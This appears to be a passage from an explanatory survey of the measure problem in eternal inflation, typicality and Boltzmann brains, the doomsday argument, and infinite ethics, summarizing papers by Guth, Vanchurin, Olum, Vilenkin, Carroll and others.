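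If time can end, the shift is ordinary reasoning from evidence. A person who falls asleep may never wake, and with Z = 9 a long sleeper is only one ninth as likely to wake as a short sleeper. On waking, each subject learns that time has not yet ended, which favors the short nap by nine to one. Bousso and colleagues argue that nothing else could explain the shift. Half of those who fall asleep face a short nap, but most of those who wake have had one, so some of those who fall asleep must never wake.

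Guth and Vanchurin reply that this inference works only for finite groups. They first construct the infinite multiverse from a starting state and a rule for each next step, much as mathematicians construct the whole numbers from 1 and the rule "add one". They apply the cutoff afterwards, to take a limit. Half of the whole numbers up to N are too large to double without passing N, and the fraction stays at one half as N grows, yet every whole number can be doubled. Likewise, when observers reach the cutoff, their later years are counted at a later stage of the limit.

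On this reading, the sleepers' odds reflect what Guth and Vanchurin call time-delay bias. Suppose the experimenter writes reports in matched pairs, one for a short nap and one for a long nap, and each subject sends one off on waking. Short-nap reports arrive sooner, so in a growing multiverse more of them have arrived by any given time. With Z = 2, two short-nap reports arrive for each long-nap one. Only the order of the reports has changed, just as rearranging the whole numbers can reduce the fraction of even ones to a third.

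Bets provide a check. Suppose a subject wins $1 if his nap was short, loses $9 if it was long, and settles on waking. Averaged over everyone counted, he breaks even, because winners outnumber losers nine to one. If he instead settles an hour after the coin toss, he breaks even at equal stakes. Guth and Vanchurin prove that when a bet's payment date depends on its outcome, the fair odds can be found by treating the expansion rate of the multiverse as an interest rate. An imaginary bank that paid this rate to all its depositors would always break even because new deposits would grow just as fast, although they note that on Earth it would be a Ponzi scheme.

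They also ask whether a physicist could choose the mass of the Higgs particle by taking a nap. She arranges for a friend to wake her a minute after the measurement if it gives the value she prefers, and an hour after if it does not. When she wakes, she should give odds of Z to 1 that the measurement gave her preferred value. Yet the two outcomes are equally likely if she compares them at the same clock time, two or three hours after the measurement. She has not influenced the particle. The odds on waking favor her preferred value because the multiverse contains more copies of her in the first hour of the experiment than in any later hour, so that hour dominates the average.

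These calculations show that the limit can be used without contradiction, but not that it gives the right probabilities. Guth and Vanchurin acknowledge this, calling their method only a prescription and saying they know of no physical mechanism that would make it correct. They concede that a real end of time might have the advantage here, since it would leave a finite spacetime in which counting is unambiguous.

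### Olum's two axioms

In *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, Olum (2012) asked what any measure must do for its results to count as probabilities, and proposed two axioms. The updating axiom requires an observer's probabilities to stay the same between two moments if she learns nothing new and if every life that includes either moment includes both. The last condition excludes cases of death and duplication. The agreement axiom requires indistinguishable observers who are together to agree on the chance of any event they can all observe.

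Imagine a machine that creates three observers every hour forever, each with a card in his pocket that he has not looked at. In each group of three, one card is blue and two are red. The three can meet in a shared living room, and they know that exactly one of them has the blue card. A measure must give each of them the same chance of having it, which is 1/3.

The machine then closes the doors and rearranges the rooms into pairs. The two red-card observers from batch N join the blue-card observers from batches 2N − 1 and 2N, so the reds of batch 2, for example, go with the blues of batches 3 and 4. Everyone gets a partner, which is possible only because the batches never end. Time runs slowly in the rooms that have to wait, so when the doors open again, every observer's own clock shows half an hour since his creation. Each pair has exactly one blue card, so agreement now requires each observer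 to say 1/2. But the updating axiom still requires each observer to say 1/3, because everyone knew in advance what would happen and nobody has learned anything about his own card.

No measure can satisfy both axioms in this world. The proof assumes nothing about how the measure works, so it also applies to measures not yet invented. It does not apply to every eternally inflating universe, although Olum shows that the same conflict arises in a version of this world with exponential growth. Some approaches avoid the conflict, or keep one axiom and give up the other.

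| Approach | Updating | Agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on a shared clock, time continues | Fails | Holds | The odds move from 1/3 to 1/2 without new information |
| Cutoff on each observer's own time | Holds | Fails | People inside the count talk to people outside it |
| Cutoff on a shared clock, time ends | Holds | Holds | The universe is finite |
| Pocket-based measure | Holds | Holds, if pockets are uniform inside | Boltzmann brains and an extreme density contrast |

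If the card world ends at 10:59, it has produced 30 observers, 10 of them with blue cards. Twenty have found partners, and 10 with red cards never will. An observer who finds himself in a pair has therefore learned something, and may properly raise his probability of holding a blue card from 1/3 to 1/2. But a finite universe needs no measure, and Olum sees no reason to introduce a cutoff to handle an infinite universe and then declare it a physical boundary. The pocket-based measure obeys the axioms in simple cases because it never cuts off an observer's life partway. For the same reason, it includes the endless future in which Boltzmann brains form. Collisions between pockets also break the uniformity it relies on.

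Guth and Vanchurin in effect reject the updating axiom, and Olum argues against this with a thought experiment. In it, you are 99% sure at noon that your front door is unlocked and your back door is locked. You know that ten seconds later you will be 99% sure of the reverse, solely because of your place in the multiverse. At one second past noon a tiger appears, and either door is a ten-second run away. If you run to the front door, you will be nearly certain when you arrive that it is locked, but if you run to the back door, you are already nearly certain when you set out that it is locked. Olum considers both choices nonsense.

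The example exaggerates the effect, since at our rate of expansion the scale-factor cutoff would shift the odds by less than one part in 10¹⁶ in ten seconds. The objection still holds in principle, because even a small inconsistency violates probability theory. Bousso and colleagues respond by giving up an endless spacetime, while Guth and Vanchurin give up the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. In a world like that of the cards, anyone who keeps both must give up agreement between people in the same room.

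### Attempts to do without a cutoff

In *Watchers of the multiverse*, Garriga and Vilenkin (2012) proposed counting events along a single geodesic. Normally, almost every geodesic visits a finite number of vacua and then ends, for instance in the final crunch of a vacuum with negative energy, so the events along it depend on where it started. Garriga and Vilenkin conjecture that such a collapse bounces back into expansion, often in a different vacuum. An imaginary "watcher" following the geodesic then passes through every vacuum infinitely often, provided that there are finitely many vacua and each can be reached from the others. The relative probability of two events is the ratio in which the watcher encounters them, corrected for the greater chance of encountering larger or longer-lasting events. The order of events along one geodesic is unambiguous, and neither the starting state nor the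 choice of geodesic affects the result. According to Vilenkin, a preliminary analysis gives results much like those of the scale-factor cutoff, including a correct prediction for the cosmological constant.

The method depends on bounces whose physics nobody can yet calculate. If bounces usually lead to low-energy vacua with high entropy, Boltzmann brains generically outnumber ordinary observers, but not if bounces favor low entropy or have no preference. If stable vacua of zero energy exist, as string theory suggests, almost every path ends in one, and the watcher must follow one of the infinitely rare exceptions. The sleepers' paradox also returns, because expansion makes the watcher less likely to encounter outcomes that take longer to occur. Garriga and Vilenkin could avoid this by counting each story from its beginning, but then longer inflation would receive exponentially more weight,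 which would push the density contrast to extreme values. They chose to count only the final stage of a story, and said they did not see how to avoid the paradox in their measure or any other.

A decade later, Khoury and Wong (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation*, gave up counting. They treat probability as a reasonable expectation based on limited information, and start from the equation for a random walk between vacua along one path. They choose uniform priors, as the least informative option, for both the vacuum where the path began and how long afterwards our pocket formed. The equation stays the same when all times shift by a constant, which they take as support for a uniform prior over time. The resulting probabilities match those that Bousso derived in 2006 from the vacua a path enters. They favor vacua that a path can easily reach by a series of downward jumps, and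 place us early in the history of the multiverse, long before Boltzmann brains become common.

The choice of measure remains, since different priors reproduce different measures. Khoury and Wong grant that the prior could grow with the volume of space instead of being uniform, on the ground that later times hold more observers, and that this leads back to the pocket-based measure. Their approach lets them compare the two priors using data. Under fairly general assumptions about decay rates, they find that the evidence favors the uniform prior by an exponentially large factor. They leave observers out of the calculation because different proxies for observers give very different answers.

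Others have tried to derive the probabilities from quantum gravity. One proposal, published at the same time as Khoury and Wong's, uses a local version of the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, which governs the quantum state of the universe. Khoury and Wong say that its method is quite different from theirs but that the resulting measure appears quite similar. More recent work concerns closed universes, which are finite but have no edge. Calculations suggest that such a universe has only one possible quantum state, which seems to mean that an experiment in it could not have different outcomes. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, propose that ordinary quantum mechanics reappears, to a very good approximation, once the description includes the observer.

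Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, start from the same puzzle and connect it to the measure problem. They obtain probabilities by conditioning the quantum state on what an observer knows, without counting events in any region. Because they do not weight probabilities by the volume of the multiverse, the youngness paradox does not arise. A realistic cosmology still requires further assumptions. By the usual formula, a universe is about exp(10¹²⁰) times more likely to begin in our present vacuum, already empty, than in the high-energy state that leads to a big bang. They must therefore assume that empty space produces no Boltzmann brains. They must also assume that a universe cannot begin directly in the last, slow stage of inflation, since that would make space far too curved.

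### Whether the problem counts against inflation

As Vilenkin points out, the measure problem arises in practically every model of inflation, with or without string theory's landscape. In *Inflationary paradigm in trouble after Planck2013* (2013), Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb treated the problem as a flaw in inflation itself. Steinhardt had found the first example of eternal inflation thirty years earlier. The three argued that new data from the Planck satellite, which mapped the background radiation, favored models with a high-energy plateau, and that this worsened several old difficulties, including what they called the multiverse-unpredictability problem.

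Alan Guth, David Kaiser and Yasunori Nomura replied in *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2014) that inflation makes quantitative predictions, for instance that space is very nearly flat and that the strength of ripples in the early universe varies slightly with their size. Planck's measurements closely matched these predictions, and the three concluded that inflation was on a stronger footing than ever. Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb responded in *Inflationary schism* (2014) that their critics were defending a theory with revised assumptions and goals, different from the one in the textbooks.

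In reply to the strongest version of the charge, Olum argues that our not knowing how to calculate probabilities in an infinite universe does not mean the universe is finite. The lack of a measure is therefore not evidence against eternal inflation, but it does weaken the support that Planck's data can provide. An eternally inflating multiverse also contains infinitely many regions where observers measure strong curvature, and without a measure nobody can say that those regions are the exceptions.

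## Anthropic reasoning, the doomsday argument and infinite ethics

Even a universally accepted measure would give only the share of observers who see a particular thing. To turn that share into a prediction about ourselves, we need a further assumption about which observers we are. The usual assumption, called typicality, is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers who share our evidence. Cosmologists relied on it for years before James Hartle and Mark Srednicki challenged it in 2007.

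### Are we typical?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, compare a theory in which Jupiter's atmosphere holds far more intelligent beings than Earth does with one in which it holds none. If we assume we are typical of the intelligent beings in the solar system, the fact that we are human is evidence against the first theory. With 99 Jovians for every human, a randomly picked being has a 1 in 100 chance of being human, so the odds of the first theory relative to the second fall by a factor of 100 without any observation of Jupiter.

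Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd and blame what they call the selection fallacy. They argue that people on Earth noticed that they existed and called themselves human, and that no process selected them from a pool that included Jovians. They think we should test a theory by the probability it gives that our data exist at all, which doesn't depend on the number of Jovians.

The rule has a cost in a large universe. In another of their examples, the universe passes through many cycles, each either red or blue, and observers exist in any one cycle with probability p. If a theory has n red cycles, the probability that somebody sees red is

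P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that one theory has 1,000 red cycles, another has 10, and each cycle has a probability p of containing observers. If p is one in a million, the probability that someone sees red is about 0.001 in the first theory and 0.00001 in the second, so seeing red favors the first by 100 to 1. If p is 0.9, both probabilities are practically 1, and seeing red favors neither. In eternal inflation every possible observation occurs somewhere, so no observation could tell two such theories apart, a consequence Hartle and Srednicki accept.

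Don Page took it as a reason to reject the rule. His paper *Typicality Defended* (2007) requires the probabilities of everything an observer might see to add up to 1. If an observer in one region sees D₁ and observers in 999 other regions see D₂, both observations certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But any one observer sees only one of them, with probability 0.001 for D₁ and 0.999 for D₂. Page agrees that no physical process selected us. He compares the case to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome occurs but an observer may still calculate as if chance had picked one.

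Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, argue that ideally we should consider ourselves typical among all observers who have exactly the same information as we do. An infinite multiverse contains infinitely many of them. When they perform an experiment, the group splits according to the result, and the probability of each result is the fraction who see it. In practice nobody can calculate with such a narrow group, so Garriga and Vilenkin allow wider ones. They defend assuming typicality as a betting policy, because if everyone in the group follows it, more will win than lose.

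Garriga and Vilenkin answer the Jovian example with a second rule, the self-indication assumption, which raises a theory's starting probability in proportion to the number of observers it contains. With 99 Jovians for every human, this multiplies the first theory's odds by 100 and cancels the penalty. They adopt the rule only for the sake of argument and call it somewhat controversial.

Bousso and colleagues argue that ordinary science already assumes typicality. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, building a second laboratory would make the results of both less conclusive, because with more laboratories, at least one is more likely to get any given result by chance.

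These replies make a strong case that cosmology needs some assumption about our place among observers, but they do not establish that all observers should have equal weight. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, points out that if chances are equal within one group, they are generally unequal within another. Garriga and Vilenkin themselves give an example in which half of all civilisations are large and half are small, each has one astronomer, and nobody yet knows the size of her own civilisation. An astronomer about to measure it should expect "large" with probability 1/2. If large civilisations have 1,000 times as many people as small ones, an ordinary citizen should expect the same measurement to give "large" with probability 0.999. Garriga and Vilenkin see no contradiction, because the astronomer and the citizen know different things about themselves.

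Observation offers limited help in testing whether we are typical. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) answers the complaint that no data support our typicality by inviting readers to compare their personal details with those of the world's population. This comparison can test typicality among humans, but the paper relies on a thought experiment to extend it to other worlds. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) defends typicality assumptions that scientists can check by looking for bias in how they obtained their data, but nobody can make such a check on distant pocket universes.

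Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, treats typicality, the assumption that we are typical observers, as one more hypothesis to test. His example is dark matter, which outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one. In simplified multiverse models that fix this ratio, typical observers should find that several kinds of dark matter contribute substantially, while atypical observers could find that one kind dominates. The assumption therefore affects what astronomers should expect to detect. But other combinations of theory, selection rule and typicality predict the same number of kinds, so a successful prediction would not show which combination was right.

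### Does a theory full of Boltzmann brains refute itself?

The usual argument against theories in which Boltzmann brains predominate assumes that I am a typical observer. If such a theory were true, I would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain, and I am not. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Sean Carroll (2017) also rejects these theories, but he objects to this argument because I do not know that I am an ordinary observer. Checking that the cosmic background radiation is still there would not settle the question. A chance fluctuation would probably have dissolved by then, but in a universe full of fluctuations, most observers who remember making that check are fluctuations too.

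Carroll also wants to avoid conclusions like the one about Jupiter. The statistician Radford Neal proposed one way to do this, which is to use all my data and consider myself a random member of the group of observers with exactly those data. I know that I am not a Jovian, so the number of Jovians no longer matters. Boltzmann brains remain a problem because vast numbers of them have exactly my data.

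Carroll's own argument is that such a theory undermines the reasons for believing it. We believe a cosmological theory because of observations we remember and physics we have learned. If the theory implies that our memories are probably random, we have no reason to trust the physics that led us to it. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term from the philosopher David Albert, and recommends giving it a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

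This is a rule about what to believe, and Carroll concedes that the universe might be like that. Using the rule to conclude that our vacuum must decay would mean inferring a physical fact without observation, which is what seemed wrong in the Jovian case. In a multiverse, a cosmologist can also satisfy the rule by changing the measure instead of the theory.

Two papers from 2026 deny that the number of Boltzmann brains matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) treats the problem as a case of a general result about learning. Suppose a rule assigns one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and we have seen the values for three inputs. The 19¹⁶ rules that fit these values divide equally among the 19 possible values for any input we have not seen. Someone who considers all rules equally likely therefore learns nothing about the unseen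 values from the three she has seen. Similarly, someone who considers all states of the universe equally likely will expect the order around her to dissolve, even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains.

Learning from experience requires a prior that favors some hypotheses over others. Ebtekar and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. A short program can describe an orderly past that continues in the same way, but adding a sudden collapse into random noise makes the program much longer. They argue that with this prior, even observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will regard themselves as ordinary, and that cosmologists therefore have no reason to judge a theory by how many Boltzmann brains it predicts.

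In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a more radical version, which Müller defends and McQueen criticises. Carroll's reasoning assumes that I am one of the physical copies with my data but do not know which. It also needs a principle of indifference, due to the philosopher Adam Elga, under which I am equally likely to be any of those copies. Müller replies that I am the pattern the copies share rather than any one of them. He argues that the meaningful question is what I will experience next, and that induction makes an orderly continuation far more probable, however many Boltzmann brains there are. McQueen objects that the theory does not make clear what a self is, so it is unclear to whom its probabilities apply.

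Both papers replace one choice with another, since program length depends on the programming language. For any fixed amount of data, a suitable language can make any outcome the simplest. Müller's principle also applies beyond Boltzmann brains. If induction always takes priority over counting observers, it is unclear why we should use such counts to predict the value of the cosmological constant.

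### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument applies typicality to the future of humanity. Brandon Carter, John Leslie, Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen each put forward a version. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either S = 2 × 10¹¹ or L = 2 × 10¹⁴. If we list everyone in order of birth, someone alive today has a rank of about 10¹¹. A randomly chosen human has any particular rank up to the total with probability 1/S in the first case and 1/L in the second, so

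P(rank | S)/P(rank | L) = L/S = 1,000.

If the two totals seemed equally likely at first, the chance of the larger one falls to 1 in 1,001. Even someone who was 99% confident of the larger total should lower her confidence to about 9%.

The doomsday argument uses the self-sampling assumption, under which I reason as if I were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, I reason as if I were chosen from all observers who might exist. A future with 1,000 times as many people then starts with 1,000 times the weight, which exactly cancels the effect of my birth rank and restores the original odds.

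Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, compares self-sampling and self-indication using the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes Beauty once, on Monday. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember the first waking. When she wakes, she should put the probability of heads at 1/2 under self-sampling and at 1/3 under self-indication.

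Each answer has an uncomfortable consequence. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, the standard self-sampling probability of heads rises to 2/3, even if the experimenter has not tossed the coin yet. Self-indication gives 1/2, as one would expect, but it favors theories with more observers before anyone has made an observation. In the limit, it makes us certain that the universe is infinite. Nick Bostrom calls this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher.

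Barlow finds that the rules give similar results when there are many observers and many independent parts of the world, as there typically are in multiverse models. The rules can still disagree about an unknown that affects every part at once, such as the fraction of civilisations that survive for long.

### Doomsday in an infinite universe

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin apply the argument to infinitely many civilisations and conclude that I can learn nothing specifically about my own civilisation from my rank. Suppose that out of every ten civilisations, one is long-lived and has 99% of the people, while the other nine have S people each. Before I know my rank, I should expect with 99% probability to be in the long-lived one. But all ten have the same number of people with ranks up to S, so once I learn that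 my rank is in that range, my chance of being in the long-lived one is 1 in 10. In general, if I know that a fraction f of civilisations are long-lived, my chance of being in one is f after I learn that my rank is no higher than S.

If I do not know f, my rank is evidence about it. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, write R for L/S and calculate the share of all observers whose rank is below S:

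P(low rank | f) = 1/[1 + f(R − 1)].

With R = 1,000, this is about 0.01 for f = 0.1 and 0.5 for f = 0.001. A low rank therefore favours the smaller fraction by about 50 to 1, which makes long survival less likely for civilisations in general, and so for ours.

In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) criticised the 2006 paper for adjusting the frequency itself, as if it were a degree of belief, and argued that one should instead adjust one's confidence in different theories about the frequency. The 2013 paper does this, and the result depends strongly on one's prior beliefs. These figures apply the 2013 paper's formulas with R = 1,000.

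| Belief about f before considering rank | Chance that we are long-lived, before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 or 0.001, equally likely | 5% | 0.3% |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 50% | 14% |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 50% | 0.1% |

The last row is the original doomsday argument, in which all civilisations share one fate, so having many of them makes no difference. Similar priors can lead to very different results. Gerig and colleagues consider two models in which half of all civilisations survive each threat but the number of threats is unknown. Both models start with nearly the same chance of survival. If the probability of facing many threats falls off very steeply, the chance after considering rank is about 2%. If it falls off more slowly, and long-lived civilisations are a billion times larger than short-lived ones, the chance is about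 4 in a million. Considering rank lowers the chance of survival only slightly unless the prior allows for very small f.

*How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that there are not two separate arguments, because any doomsday effect on our own world can be rewritten as a change in how we weight the possible worlds. Self-indication also cancels the universal doomsday argument, since a universe with more long-lived civilisations has more observers. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin say they disagree with each other about whether to accept self-indication, and their calculation assumes it is false.

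The fraction f needs a measure because there are infinitely many civilisations of both kinds. Knobe and colleagues define it within a single pocket universe by counting the civilisations of each kind inside a sphere. As the sphere grows, the ratio approaches a limit that does not depend on where the sphere is centred. This method does not show how to compare one pocket with pockets of other kinds. Gerig and colleagues assume that someone has solved this problem.

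The choice of measure can also change what a low rank implies. Under the proper-time cutoff, the youngness bias is so strong that nearly everyone counted would belong to the earliest generations of their civilisation, whatever the value of f. A low rank would therefore be no evidence about f. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the bias is mild, so the formula holds well for a civilisation that lasts a few million years.

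### Adding up value in an infinite world

In some ethical theories, how good an act is depends on the total happiness in the world, and an infinite population makes that total as ambiguous as the count of observers. Suppose that infinitely many lives have a value of +1 and infinitely many have a value of −1. If we add them alternately, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If we add two positive lives before each negative one, the total goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and grows without bound. Both orderings include every life exactly once, as in the reordering of the whole numbers.

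If a world contains infinite happiness and no suffering, its total value is unambiguous, but helping someone adds only a finite amount and leaves the total unchanged. Bostrom worries that no act would then make the world better or worse, so a person who judges acts by the total would have no reason to choose one over another.

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed adding up value within a region of space and time and then letting the region grow. Frank Arntzenius and Hayden Wilkinson have developed the idea further. Roughly, one outcome is better than another if its total is higher in every sufficiently large region. If an act makes one person happier by one unit and affects nobody else, the difference is +1 in every region that includes her, so the rule can rank the two outcomes even when both totals are infinite.

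The ranking can depend on how the regions grow. Suppose one world has a life of value +1 at each positive whole number on a line and a life of value −1 at each negative whole number, while another world has no lives. Within a distance r of zero, the first world's total is always 0, so the two worlds tie. Within a distance r of the point 10, its total is 20 whenever r exceeds 10, so the populated world is better. If the region stretches twice as far to the right of zero as to the left, the total grows without limit as the region expands.

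Knobe and colleagues trace the trouble in ethics to the same infinite repetition that causes the measure problem in physics. But frequencies are less sensitive than totals to the choice of region. On the same line, the fraction of good lives tends to one half whether the region is centred on 0 or 10, and only the lopsided region changes that limit, to two thirds.

The parallel does not hold for everyday choices, because comparing them ethically does not always require a sum over the whole world. Knobe and colleagues hold that an act is right if it increases the total happiness of some finite group and affects nobody else. If it makes three people happier by two units each and one person unhappier by one, the net gain is five in whatever order we count. Cosmologists cannot use this shortcut, because a prediction compares two infinite sets of observers, and no finite group of differences determines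 their ratio.

The shortcut fails if an act's effects continue forever or if its consequences include infinitely many people. It also assumes that people should base decisions only on what their acts can cause. Knobe and colleagues imagine a novelist deciding whether to work on his book or watch television, while infinitely many exact duplicates face the same choice. If he decides to work, he has reason to think that most of the duplicates will too. Knobe and colleagues assume that he should ignore this because he cannot cause what the duplicates do. Someone who thinks he should take it into account must compare outcomes that differ in infinitely many places, and so needs a rule for infinite sums.

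Many reasons for acting do not involve totals. A father who comforts his crying daughter does so because he cares about her, whether or not infinitely many identical girls are crying elsewhere. An art collector who values a painting because nothing like it exists anywhere is mistaken, although she might settle for its being the only one within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs. Knobe and colleagues apply the same distinction to human extinction. The existence of duplicates elsewhere is no consolation if we fear extinction because of the people and institutions we would lose, but it does remove the fear that the universe would then contain nothing like humanity.
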